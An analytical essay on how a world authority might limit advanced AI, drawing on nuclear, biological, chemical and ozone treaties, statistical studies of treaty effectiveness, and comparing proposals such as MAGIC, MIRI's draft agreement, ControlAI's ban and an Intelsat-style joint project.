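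Signore Galilei suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than limited, targeted enforcement. The later history of nuclear weapons gives this some support, but the events of 1946 give it less. The Soviet proposal would have created a much weaker international body than Baruch's, and the Americans still wouldn't accept it. A modest authority, like an ambitious one, can fail if one side has to take most of the risk.

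### Four later treaties

Governments later agreed on less ambitious treaties to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These treaties differ in who checks for cheating and who can punish it.

| Treaty | Who checks | Who can punish | A serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The IAEA | The Security Council, or states acting on their own | North Korea's bomb programme |
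| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No inspectorate | The Security Council | The Soviet weapons programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | A specialised agency in The Hague | The members and the Security Council | Syria's chemical attacks |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Governments report their own figures, and scientists measure the air | The members, including through trade restrictions | Illegal production in eastern China |

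In the 1940s and 1950s, people treated the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries and the growth of existing arsenals as closely related, according to Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021). The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly separated the two problems. Under it, five countries kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the others promised not to acquire any and received access to peaceful nuclear technology.

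The IAEA's inspectors originally concentrated on places that governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared work until the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then developed an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and many countries have accepted it. The case of North Korea showed that enforcement was also weak. In 1992, well before the country had a working bomb, inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples, but no government was willing to fight a war over the problem. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

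Individual states, rather than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), have enforced nuclear rules, sometimes violently. In June 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. An AI agency that only inspected would likewise leave punishment to its strongest members, who might act for reasons of their own.

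Nuclear weapons have still spread far less than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This record is encouraging, but the treaty explains only part of it. American allies could also rely on American protection, and bombs are expensive to build.

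The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

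Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its biological defence work and its drug companies. In AI, as in biology, weapons research and ordinary research can use the same equipment and leave few signs outside the building.

Chemical weapons have much stricter controls. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and civilian factories, and it confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten airstrikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine,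 killing civilians. Russia blocked action in the Security Council, and the OPCW's members imposed a mild penalty in 2021, suspending Syria's voting rights.

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the four. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. It restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, which is the feature Barrett and Dannenberg admire. It also has a fund that pays poorer countries to comply. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

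The gas was detectable in the air, so nobody had to enter a Chinese factory to discover this violation. The chemical industry had also developed substitutes, so governments could ban the old products at a bearable cost. Better technology therefore helped make the agreement easier to keep and to check. An agreement on AI will probably be harder to keep, because developers racing towards superintelligence don't regard a weaker system as an adequate substitute.

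### What treaties achieve on average

These four cases are famous, so they may be unusual. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) puts the number of treaties at over 250,000. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues looked for every study that had measured the effects of treaties statistically. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that the project took ten years and that his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases. They found 224 suitable studies.

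Only 82 of these studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The studies measured very different things, such as trade and children's health, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 5 gives a Z-statistic of 2, which is unlikely to be due to chance, while the same estimate with a standard error of 10 gives only 1. The combined results therefore show how consistently studies found evidence of an effect but reveal little about its size.

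Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that some treaties may have done harm. For example, studies had linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour.

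The team also compared four features that negotiators might include: complaints procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement seemed to make a difference outside trade and finance. Poirier defines it as the possibility that a court, committee or other legal authority will impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* concludes that treaties in the other five fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

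This looks bad for an AI agency that could inspect but not punish. However, the transparency rules in many treaties only require governments to report on themselves, which reveals much less than an inspector inside a nuclear plant would. The averages also combine very different agreements. When a government breaks a treaty on how it treats its own citizens, other countries have little reason to retaliate. A country that cheats on an AI agreement could endanger the others directly, so they would have stronger reasons to respond.

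Trade treaties worked whether or not they had formal enforcement, perhaps because members can easily withdraw the benefits from a country that cheats. An AI agreement could work similarly by giving only members access to advanced chips or safe AI systems. Losing access would be a punishment short of war, though it might not deter a country that expected to become dominant by cheating.

Treaties also seemed to do better when fewer countries negotiated them. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five. This favours starting with the few countries that can build the most advanced AI instead of waiting for nearly 200 to agree. But small groups tend to consist of countries that already want the same thing, and that may be why their treaties did better.

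Studies done soon after a treaty's adoption found larger effects than later studies did. Poirier suspects that negotiations and the attention they attract change behaviour more than the law does. If so, an agreement that needs to last for decades can't rely on early enthusiasm.

### Selection bias

Selection bias is a problem for all such comparisons. States choose which treaties to join, and they may choose the ones they would comply with anyway, in which case the treaty gets credit for behaviour it didn't cause.

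Suppose 120 countries have little interest in nuclear weapons and another 30 have a strong interest. With or without a treaty, 2% of the first group and 40% of the second would try to build them. If only the first group joins a treaty, members will pursue nuclear weapons far less often than non-members. The treaty will look extremely effective even though it has not changed what any country does.

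A better comparison is between similar countries. Suppose 15 of the strongly interested countries had joined and three of them (20%) tried to build a bomb, compared with six (40%) of the 15 that stayed out. The treaty might then have halved the rate among these countries. But this comparison could still mislead if the 15 that joined had private reasons to be less interested.

A treaty can also look worse than it is because of which countries join and when. A repressive government may sign a human rights treaty to improve its reputation, and countries may adopt strong rules only for problems that are already getting worse. The apparent benefit of enforcement is uncertain too, because countries might accept penalties mainly when they intend to comply. If so, adding penalties to a treaty among less willing countries would achieve less than the averages suggest.

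Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's 2016 study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to deal with this problem by using a statistical method that allows for both visible and hidden reasons why a country might ratify the treaty. It found that countries that ratified were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple count of members and non-members, but it depends on how well the method estimates hidden motives.

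A similar dispute concerned promises that governments make to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments. Beth Simmons found that governments mostly kept these promises. Jana von Stein replied that the agreement had mainly screened out governments that wouldn't have complied. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that selection bias is a problem but argues that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. A treaty that only screened would be of little use for AI, because the developers who most need restraint would be outside it.

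Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is more relevant to AI than the average for all security treaties, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty tries to stop countries from acquiring a dangerous technology and has an agency to check on them. But the result doesn't show that the treaty could have restrained the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, which kept their arsenals. An agreement to prevent superintelligence would most need to bind those closest to building it.

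### The trade-off between transparency and security

Statistics on treaties also leave out agreements that nobody signed. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on arms races when an agreement could give them the same balance of power for less money. They argue that states avoid agreements because inspectors may learn too much. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain the arms races, because a state could prove its honesty by opening its territory to inspectors.

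They model one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. The monitoring state offers a reward for restraint, such as a better settlement of their disputes, and withdraws the reward if it catches the other state cheating. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, the state that might arm will keep the deal if:

(chance of losing the reward) × (value of the reward) ≥ (chance that arming succeeds) × (gain from the new weapons) − (cost of trying)

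Suppose that the reward is worth 10, new weapons are worth 50, and trying to build them costs 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, cheating is worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The cheater loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons become obvious, or if it fails and inspectors detect it. If inspectors detect a fraction *d* of failed attempts, the probability of losing the reward is 0.1 + 0.9*d*. The deal can therefore hold if *d* is at least a third. If arming were faster and had a 15% chance of success, *d* would have to be at least about 59%.

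Spies and satellites can sometimes achieve the necessary detection rate without inspectors. Otherwise, the state has to admit inspectors, who may discover where its bases are, how weak its army is or how to overthrow its government. Suppose that inspections with a detection rate above 50% would reveal so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the deal. An agreement on the slower arms programme could then work with a detection rate from 33% to 50%. No agreement could work for the faster one, because inspections good enough to prevent cheating would reveal too much.

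In this model, inspections can prevent a deal because they reveal more than whether a state is cheating. If they revealed only that, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on several historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies could count them. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and only intrusive inspections could have given enough warning of a switch. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have shown how badly prepared it was for war.

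Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded it in 2003, and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Its government still obstructed inspectors, who wanted to visit presidential palaces and the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had reportedly placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took Saddam's resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. A country that refused to open its data centres might have equally good reasons to protect other secrets, and inspectors would find it hard to tell whether it was also hiding a violation.

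Better procedures can sometimes make it possible to check compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to enforce limits on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides later agreed to a narrower system. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 possible.

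Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could also help by inspecting a country and reporting only whether it had complied. This may be the best argument for having an international AI agency, rather than rivals, carry out inspections. Both sides would have to believe that the agency was honest and that spies hadn't infiltrated it, which would be difficult after the weapons inspections in Iraq. Better satellites and other sensors reduce the need for inspections, and open societies are easier to monitor from outside.

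Some critics think monitoring is not the main obstacle. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that the two sides must be open to a deal before anyone can work out how to check it.

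Conflicting aims clearly matter, but they don't explain why bitter enemies limited some weapons and not others. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but succeeded a few years later in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without visiting them. Trachtenberg's argument better explains why agreements collapse after working for years, since good monitoring can't keep a country in an agreement it no longer wants. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the parties had already abandoned the INF Treaty and several others when Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023.

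### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Most of the differences between AI and nuclear technology make AI harder to control. Governments paid for and ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead AI development. A world authority would therefore need agreements between governments, and those governments would need to be able to control their own companies. Companies are easier to punish than nuclear-armed states, but a government that sees its companies as a source of military strength may not want to punish them.

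The commercial value of AI also makes restraint harder. Businesses already use AI throughout the economy, whereas in the 1940s nuclear energy was in use in only a few places and nobody knew what it would be worth. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two features of a technology affect the prospects for arms control: how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely it is used in the armed forces and the economy. Inspections have to be more intrusive when the uses look alike, and they expose more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread. AI seems to pose both problems, since the same model can write advertisements or plan a cyberattack.

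Software is also much easier to copy than uranium. Inspectors can notice a theft of plutonium by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy a finished AI model without removing anything. An authority that owned every large AI project, as the Atomic Development Authority would have owned every dangerous plant, could therefore lose control of its most dangerous product without knowing it.

Ideas are even harder to contain. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union despite heavy security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes how the philosopher Toby Ord uses this history to reject plans to leave safety work until shortly before powerful AI arrives. Even with security like that at Los Alamos, he expects the key ideas to leak and rival teams to stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research. A joint project that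 banned all rivals would ease the time pressure only if the ban stopped people from using the leaked ideas.

Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack, so a small amount of cheating may not matter. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred bombs needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because hidden weapons change the balance of power less. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops bringing a strategic advantage. If a single secret AI project could overtake everyone, an agreement would need the very high detection rates that states find hardest to accept.

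The main difference in the authority's favour, at least for now, is that advanced AI requires a large number of chips. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI had lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology, which is still true of ordinary AI. But the largest training runs depend on advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. *Silicon Sovereigns* observes that nuclear energy relies on well-defined techniques and unevenly distributed materials. Chips are the closest thing AI has to such a material, and a country that loses its supply can't replace it by finding a new mine, as it might with uranium.

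The amount of uranium-235 needed for an explosive chain reaction depends mainly on physics, so inspectors today can work from figures similar to those of 1970. Inspectors who count AI chips would have no fixed figure, because better training methods keep reducing the compute that a dangerous system needs.

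## Proposed designs for a world AI authority

An agreement to limit AI compute would need someone with the power to change the limits, decide who has broken them, and decide when they are no longer needed. Designs for a world authority differ mainly in who would have these powers and whether anyone else could take them away.

### A single lawful developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy et al., 2023) proposes the clearest example of a joint project with all rivals banned. Members would block all training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) other than the consortium's own. The United States and China might lead the founding coalition, but every country could join and share the benefits. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules.

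MAGIC's main job would be technical safety research. Its scientists would first try to build systems that were about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, and that they could prove safe. They would move on to more powerful systems only if they succeeded. If they couldn't find a proof, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs may be less capable and less attractive to customers, and so would lose to unsafe ones in an open market, but the ban would remove that competition.

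Safety research could be dangerous if it leaked. If MAGIC found a way to get the same abilities from a much smaller model, anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models could make them far more powerful. The consortium would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. Its scientists would risk prison for revealing secrets and could not join similar projects after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that so much secrecy and centralisation might slow the research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise.

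The MAGIC proposal explicitly leaves open whether governments would agree to the ban and what laws would enforce it. It also gives no voting rule and does not explain who would appoint MAGIC's director or what members could do if the director ignored them. An ordinary research institute could settle such matters later, but MAGIC's members might not be able to, because MAGIC would have the only advanced AI in the world.

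*Taking control* combines MAGIC with a requirement that developers show a system's risk is acceptably low before they proceed. This requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, but someone still has to know what would count as proof.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has far more legal detail and no joint laboratory. Scher and colleagues would sort training runs by size:

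| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from specific exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times as much compute.

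Countries would also have to move every large group of AI chips into registered facilities within 120 days. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group small enough to stay unregistered would be too slow for a large training run.

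Because training methods keep improving, a cap on compute alone would not stop AI from becoming more capable. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites. They call this prohibition regrettable but necessary.

The research ban could also prohibit some safety research. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings, which made chatbots much more useful and commercially valuable. The draft might make similar work illegal. Officials could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, but they would have to judge in advance whether a line of research would make AI safer or only more capable.

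An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips, approves techniques and proposes new limits. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's head could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments at a review conference every three years, but the United States and China could ignore them and change the rules for every country in the agreement.

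The Council could punish a violation by imposing extra monitoring, taking away chips or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" against a project that aims at superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

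The Council's weakness is that it acts only by consensus. China and the United States could each veto a surprise inspection of one of their own sites. Either could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, or that its military strike had been unjustified. In 1946, Bernard Baruch wanted to abolish the veto to avoid this problem. Scher and colleagues instead expect each of the two countries to gather its own intelligence and be willing to act alone. This is probably more realistic, but the agreement would then restrain its two most important members mainly through their fear of each other.

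The draft might still carry less risk of tyranny than MAGIC because it creates no powerful AI for anyone to capture. Scher and colleagues concede that tracking chips and researchers would help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, since a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That is a good reason to prefer their agreement to a race, but it doesn't show that a milder agreement wouldn't be enough.

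*The Closing Window* (August 2026) explains why this kind of agreement gets harder with time. People could keep using existing AI systems as long as none of them is catastrophically dangerous. Once a catastrophically dangerous system exists, an authority has to monitor how people run AI as well as how they train it, including on small groups of chips. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing systems were safe enough to keep running. That judgement may already be out of date, since Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 over its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

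### Ending a ban

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had succeeded for years and experts agreed that their methods worked. They also want strong protection against misuse and a cautious AI project that the whole world can monitor. Their agreement gives researchers time for technical safety work but doesn't fund or organise it, so a ban could last for decades simply because too few people were trying to solve the problem.

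Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. An AI agreement could let a council of experts decide when it should end, but governments might not accept the council's view of how much risk is tolerable. The agreement could instead end when a list of specific technical problems, like the prize problems in mathematics, had been solved. This would be easier to check, but companies would have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of the list without making AI safe, and others might try to prolong a ban that was no longer needed.

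Finke recommends a fixed period of restrictions. During that period, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them, and countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

The two proposals set very different notice periods for withdrawal. Scher and colleagues require a year, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. Finke suggests four months, roughly the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider suddenly caught up. Shorter notice would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would leave the other members less time to stop a country that was leaving in order to race.

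### ControlAI's prohibition

Andrea Miotti co-wrote the MAGIC proposal and now runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, he argues that the United States should ban the development of superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement. Each member would enforce the ban in its own territory, and members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build superintelligence.

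The essay proposes no central body, so of the four degrees of authority, its proposal fits a set of agreed rules backed by strong members. It also gives no compute limit or other test of when a company has started to develop superintelligence. Governments would need such a test to enforce the ban, though a short essay for general readers can leave it out. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's longer plan, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and then build a lasting system of international oversight. After that, the main task would be research on a science of intelligence and on AI that is safe by design.

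Like dynomight, Miotti argues that solving alignment would not stop somebody else from building an unsafe AI. He answers political doubts by pointing out that people were also pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But states have still built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would have to prevent anyone from building one, because the danger may begin as soon as it is built.

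### An agency on the nuclear model

Under the nuclear model, countries and companies would keep their own AI projects, which an agency would inspect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises Haydn Belfield's four-part proposal: national regulation based on compute, an International AI Agency similar to the IAEA, a Secure Chips Agreement similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a partnership between allied governments and companies to build the most advanced AI. The chips agreement could offer access to the technology in return for inspections, as the nuclear treaty does.

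The IAEA's decision rule has an advantage over the one in MIRI's draft. No country on the IAEA's 35-member board has a veto, so the board can find that a powerful country has broken the rules even if that country objects. An AI agency with the same rule could expose a violation by the United States or China, but either country could veto any punishment by the UN Security Council.

Safety research would stay with companies, universities and national institutes. Some of the agency's tasks would depend more than others on the success of that research. Inspectors could count chips without knowing anything about alignment, but they would need a reliable test of a model's aims to certify that it was safe, and no such test exists.

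*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews literature in which critics object that AI develops faster than international institutions can respond. They also doubt that governments agree enough about the danger. Both objections apply to every design that needs a treaty, and they matter more for stricter treaties.

### A joint project like CERN or Intelsat

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a popular model for joint AI research. Its member states each have one vote on its governing council and contribute according to their national income, and its scientists publish their results. This model would suit a laboratory that studied alignment without building powerful AI itself better than it would suit a project to build AGI, because publishing that project's results would help everyone else build AGI too.

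Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the satellite organisation is a useful addition to the usual models because AGI, like satellite communications, would mainly have commercial uses. When Intelsat began in 1964, members voted roughly in proportion to how much they would use the system. The United States had 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days of disagreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it forever. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

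Intelsat shows that a dominant country may share control of an important technology when it expects to gain from doing so. It is weaker evidence that such a country would later give up control of AGI, because satellites did not make the United States strong enough to ignore the other members.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a detailed plan on this history. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and companies could buy shares, and the project would encourage China to join. Members would ban advanced AI training outside the project, although the ban would directly cover only the members. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work.

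The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other founders 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that agreed not to train advanced models, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as which aims to give the AI or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

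The United States might be able to pass the first of these two tests alone. Only countries could vote, and until the last 23% of shares was sold, only 77% would exist. If the project counted only those shares, the United States would have about 68% of the votes, which is more than the required two-thirds. The main limit on it would then be the second test, which requires it to persuade five of the other eight founders. Any four of them could block a major decision by voting together.

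The plan also gives the founders some physical control. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use it. Forethought includes these measures in case the United States tries to take over once the project has created AGI. They are the most specific protection against capture in any of these designs, but nobody knows whether they would work against a government that had prepared to disable them.

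Forethought's approach to safety is very different from the one in MIRI's draft. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner. It would also gain a large enough lead to slow down at critical moments, if only for a few months at a time. The plan is worthwhile if researchers can align each new system in that time. If alignment takes decades, as Scher and colleagues fear, the project would reach the dangerous stage sooner without having solved alignment.

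### Designs without a central authority

Some writers seek the benefits of coordination without creating a new authority. In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom suggests letting one or more companies develop AGI and encouraging people and institutions around the world to buy shares in them. The companies would improve their internal governance and follow a government's rules for responsible AI, and countries could add international agreements where useful and feasible. He calls the model "very imperfect" but thinks it is more practical than the alternatives, particularly if AGI arrives soon.

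A country with a large stake in the winning company would lose less by coming second, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues this makes the leader more careful. But the shares are valuable only if the company's home government respects them. If AGI made that government much stronger than the others, the government could seize the company or tax away the profits. Bostrom wants measures to make this less likely, but foreign shareholders might have no way to enforce them. Shared ownership also relies on the home government to stop a reckless company, and does nothing by itself to stop one in another country.

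Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that states will sabotage a rival's AI project if necessary to stop the rival from gaining overwhelming power. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or cooling with cyberweapons, and finally bomb its data centres. To make this deterrence more stable, they propose that states build data centres far from cities and clarify how they would escalate. They also propose controls to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

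Deterrence by sabotage needs no treaty, so it falls below even the first degree of authority. It would also need no central body that a tyrant could capture. Whether the threat would deter anyone depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. Suppose a state's project costs 1 unit, success is worth 50, and rivals have a chance *q* of stopping it. The project is worth trying if 50 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 1, so the state gives up only if *q* exceeds 98%. Retaliation that harms the state in other ways would lower this figure, but would also bring the two sides closer to war. Sabotage could still delay a state that it failed to deter, as long as the rivals kept finding the project and were willing to attack again.

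Sabotage can also miss dangerous projects, because states attack projects that they think will make a rival powerful. They might ignore a careless company in a friendly country. Two rivals might also advance at the same speed, with neither alarmed enough to attack, until one lost control of its AI.

Of these designs, a set of overlapping bodies is closest to what already exists. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists several examples, including a UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI, UNESCO's ethical recommendations, a network of national AI safety institutes, and China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It recommends a system centred on the UN. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would connect several bodies through one treaty and give them more authority over more dangerous AI. Low-risk AI would need no international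 rules, higher-risk AI would need a licence, only a joint laboratory could build very high-risk AI, and nobody could build the most dangerous kind until it was safe enough.

### Centralised and fragmented governance

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compare one central organisation with many separate ones in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They draw on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements.

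A central body has more political power than several separate ones, and its rules are less likely to contradict each other. It is also cheaper to take part in, which helps poor countries that can't send experts to dozens of meetings. When there are several bodies, governments can choose the one that suits them. Rich countries did this in the 1980s and 1990s, when they moved disputes over intellectual property from a UN agency to the trade system, where they could enforce their claims with trade penalties.

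Central bodies tend to be slow and hard to reform. In 1947, 23 countries finished the first round of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in seven months. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, had more than 120 participants and lasted over seven years. A central body also has to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that nearly all accept. Cihon and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the details of the body's design, and that a badly designed one could be worse than none because it would be hard to replace.

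Their comparison covers AI policy in general, from privacy to weapons, and whether one body or several works better depends on the task. Several bodies can study AI's dangers at once, and if one makes a mistake, another may notice. But a single gap can defeat a ban on dangerous training. If nine organisations apply a strict limit and a tenth applies a loose one, a reckless company has a reason to move to a country that follows the tenth. This favours one common limit, but the body that sets the limit doesn't also have to run the laboratories or command the forces that enforce it.

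MIRI's draft avoids some of the slowness by letting the United States and China make all the important decisions. It could also combine strict rules with wide membership, provided that those two can pressure other countries into joining. The other countries would have little reason to regard the arrangement as fair, which could make them more willing to cheat.

### Who could stop whom

| Design | Degree of authority | Who could stop a reckless developer | Who could stop the authority | Does it assume alignment is solved? |
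|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Joint project with rivals banned | Member governments, through cloud companies and chip controls | Unclear, since the proposal has no voting rule | No, but MAGIC can make progress only if it finds a proof of safety |
| MIRI's draft | Inspecting agency with power to forbid training | Any member, by force if necessary | The United States or China, by veto | No |
| ControlAI's prohibition | Agreed rules | Each government at home, and members together abroad | No central body to stop | No |
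| Nuclear-style agency | Inspecting agency | National governments, after the agency reports a violation | Its member states | Only if it has to certify models as safe |
| Intelsat for AGI | Joint project with rivals banned | Members at home, with trade penalties for outsiders | Four founders voting together on major decisions, or a founder with a working shutdown switch | It assumes that a lead of months or a few years is enough |
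| Open global investment | Agreed rules, mostly national | The company's home government | The home government, while it is still stronger than the company | Largely |
| Threatened sabotage | None | A rival state that notices in time | No central body to stop | No, but it provides no time for research unless the threats work |
| Overlapping bodies | Mostly agreed rules | National governments | Members can ignore or leave each body | No common answer |

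A world authority that can reliably stop a reckless developer is usually also harder for others to stop. MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem because its authority would only forbid things. If the authority collapsed or someone took control of it, there would be no official superintelligence for a dictator to use. But the world would also go without the benefits of more powerful AI for as long as the ban lasted.

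### A non-member starts a prohibited training run

Suppose a country outside the agreement has 10,000 H100 chips and uses them to start a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's upper limit. At 40% of the chips' top speed, the run would pass the limit in three days and finish in about ten months. American intelligence finds the site after two months.

The country has not violated MIRI's draft agreement, because it never joined. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that members do not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others. The members have already stopped selling the country chips, and they now try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these fail, the United States, China or any other member can attack the data centre without the Council's permission. The attacker publishes its reasons, and the other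 members agree not to retaliate. The attack ends when the coalition confirms that the work has stopped or that the chips are gone.

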